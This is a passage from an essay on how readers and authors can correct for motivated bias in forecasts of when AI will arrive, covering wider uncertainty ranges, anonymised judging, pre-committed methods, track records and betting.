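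### Widening the range or correcting the date

Armstrong and Sotala answered by greatly increasing the uncertainty around any predicted date for AI. A wider range adds both earlier and later dates, so readers don't have to decide whose motives are worse.

An author might forecast a median wait of eight years for AI, with an 80% chance that it takes between four and 16 years. A reader who suspects bias keeps the median but widens the 80% range to between two and 32 years. The table uses a lognormal distribution for the wait, which is a bell curve on a scale where each equal step doubles the wait.

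| Wait for AI | Author's probability | Probability with the wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 years | 10% | 26% |
| Less than 8 years | 50% | 50% |
| More than 16 years | 10% | 26% |
| More than 24 years | 2% | 15% |

If an unbiased author would have given a median of 24 years, widening the range helps, because it raises the chance of a wait at least that long from 2% to 15%. But that chance should be 50%. Widening also more than doubles the chance of AI within four years, which makes little sense if the reader's complaint was that the author's desire for AI made the forecast too early. Widening the range is reasonable when nobody knows which way an author is biased, but it can't correct a bias in a known direction.

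Some decisions can avoid the problem by depending less on the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AI with military planning, where planners prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing on how likely they are. They suggest deciding in advance which developments should prompt a change of plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own. People with opposite motives could agree on such a trigger, but they might still disagree about whether AI had reached it.

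Vavova warns that we can't, in general, correct for an influence without knowing how it affected us. The same is true of other people's forecasts, so adding a fixed number of years to every enthusiast's forecast is unreliable. A correction that makes forecasts more accurate in one period may make them less accurate in the next.

Suppose an enthusiast always says that the next milestone is ten years away. In a slow period, two milestones take 30 years each, so both forecasts are 20 years too early. In a fast period, two more take five years each, so both forecasts are five years too late. A reader who learned from the slow period to add 20 years would be 25 years too late in the fast one. If the reader instead added 7.5 years, the average error across the four forecasts, the errors would cancel out, but every forecast would still miss by 12.5 years, the same as the average miss without any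 correction.

AI forecasts were too early in the first decades, but in recent years they have mostly been too late. In 2021, Lifland corrected for other people's supposed bias towards early dates, and he has since moved his own median about 27 years earlier.

### Checking a single forecast

Armstrong and Sotala recommend hiding the author's name when judging forecasts by non-experts, whose word carries no special weight. A reader who already knows the name can ask whether the argument would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, an American terrorist. The aim is to judge the argument the same way whoever wrote it.

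Armstrong and Sotala did not test this method, but Carter and McKenna describe evidence of the problem it addresses. In a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people rated the expertise of invented scientists. The ratings depended on whether the scientists' views on subjects like global warming and nuclear waste fitted the raters' own politics.

When a forecast rests on inside knowledge, hiding the author's name also hides the reason to believe the forecast. A biased reader may also imagine the other author in a biased way. Ballantyne similarly warns that when people argue against their own first judgement, a common technique for reducing bias, the harder they try, the more they often convince themselves that they were right the first time.

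Authors can limit their own choices by fixing the definition of AI, the data and the method before they know what date will result. According to Sarma and colleagues, different framings of the same definition can shift dates by 10 to 15 years, and different definitions can shift them by much more. An author who chooses the definition last can therefore more or less choose the date. Research on expert judgement gives some support for following a rule. Armstrong and Sotala report that where experts judge poorly, a simple model built from the experts' own criteria often does better than they do. But an author who knows the subject well may guess the result of a calculation before doing it.

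The next step is to find out which assumptions the date depends on. A simplified version of the AI Futures Project's argument about when AI could replace programmers shows how. In April 2026, AI could complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. Suppose it must instead manage tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 working hours. The length of task then has to double

log<sub>2</sub>(2,000 ÷ 3) = 9.4 times.

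At one doubling every four months, that takes 3.1 years. The table varies both assumptions, using figures the project's forecasters have held at different times.

| Task that AI must manage | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Three years of work | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |

An author could move this date by about two years by picking the figures that suited them. Doubts about the model matter far more, because someone who thinks long software tasks are a poor guide to other human work could accept every number in the table and still expect human-level AI decades later. A reader who suspects a motive should therefore look hardest at why the author chose this model.

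For models that extend a historical trend, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining a change to some part of history that the model ignores, and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, did well because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. But Robin Hanson's model, which uses the dates of past economic revolutions to predict another, contradicted many plausible views of how societies develop. Bias can still affect this check, because someone has to judge which alternative histories are plausible.

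### Collecting and testing forecasts

Asking more people helps most when their estimates are independent. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado note in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence* that independent pieces of evidence should support a claim more strongly than dependent ones. If two informative forecasters from the first table both say "soon" without consulting each other or using the same evidence, the reader's belief should rise from 20% to 69%. If the second only repeats the first, it should rise to 43%, the same as after one forecast.

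Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. Suppose 100 people's forecast dates vary at random with a standard deviation of 15 years. Their average will usually be within three years of the average for the wider group they were drawn from. But if their field attracts optimists, and this makes the group's forecasts five years too early on average, a larger sample from the same field won't correct this. Organisers need people with different interests, and should collect their answers before they see one another's.

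Anonymity removes one reason to please an employer or an audience, but a forecaster may still sincerely wish for a particular outcome. The evidence that anonymity changes forecasts is modest, because the surveys that gave somewhat later dates than public statements also differed from them in other ways.

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. It is most useful when it covers facts that others can check, such as shares, employers and donors. Asking authors whether they feel biased is less useful. Ballantyne describes people who accepted that they were biased in general but denied it about any judgement they had made recently. They were more willing to admit favouring their friends and children, perhaps because they also wanted to seem loyal. An author might likewise admit to hoping for a cure for a parent's illness more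 readily than to protecting an investment.

Ballantyne mentions that college deans and journal editors have to leave a decision to others when they have an interest in it, and wonders whether a similar rule could work for beliefs. If everyone with a stake in AI stopped forecasting, we would lose what insiders know. A compromise is to let insiders forecast but have outsiders write the questions and score the answers. Sarma and colleagues want this kind of checking done in universities, governments and civil society, so that it doesn't depend on one institution.

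Readers can use an author's track record to measure reliability instead of guessing at motives. If an author has said "within two years" about 20 milestones and 12 arrived in time, a reasonable probability for their next "within two years" is about 60%, whatever their motives. With only 20 forecasts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The record also has to be complete, because both authors and critics can select the forecasts that support their case. Even a good record on short-term forecasts may not indicate accuracy on long-term ones. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their views on long-term risks.

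Betting gives authors a reason to care about accuracy. Carter and McKenna cite two studies as evidence that financial incentives can reduce motivated reasoning. But larger rewards mostly did not reduce wishful thinking in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. The incentive is weaker still when the forecast date is far away. If money earns 5% a year, a prize of $1,000 in 2046 is worth about $377 in 2026, and a forecaster who is 78 in 2026 probably won't live to collect it.

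Bets on AI have their own problems. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, or to make money unimportant, gains little by winning a bet that it will come soon. An employee whose shares would soar if AI came early might bet on a late date as insurance, without believing it. These problems are smaller with modest bets on milestones a year or two away, such as a benchmark score, because the winner can expect to collect and the money will still matter.
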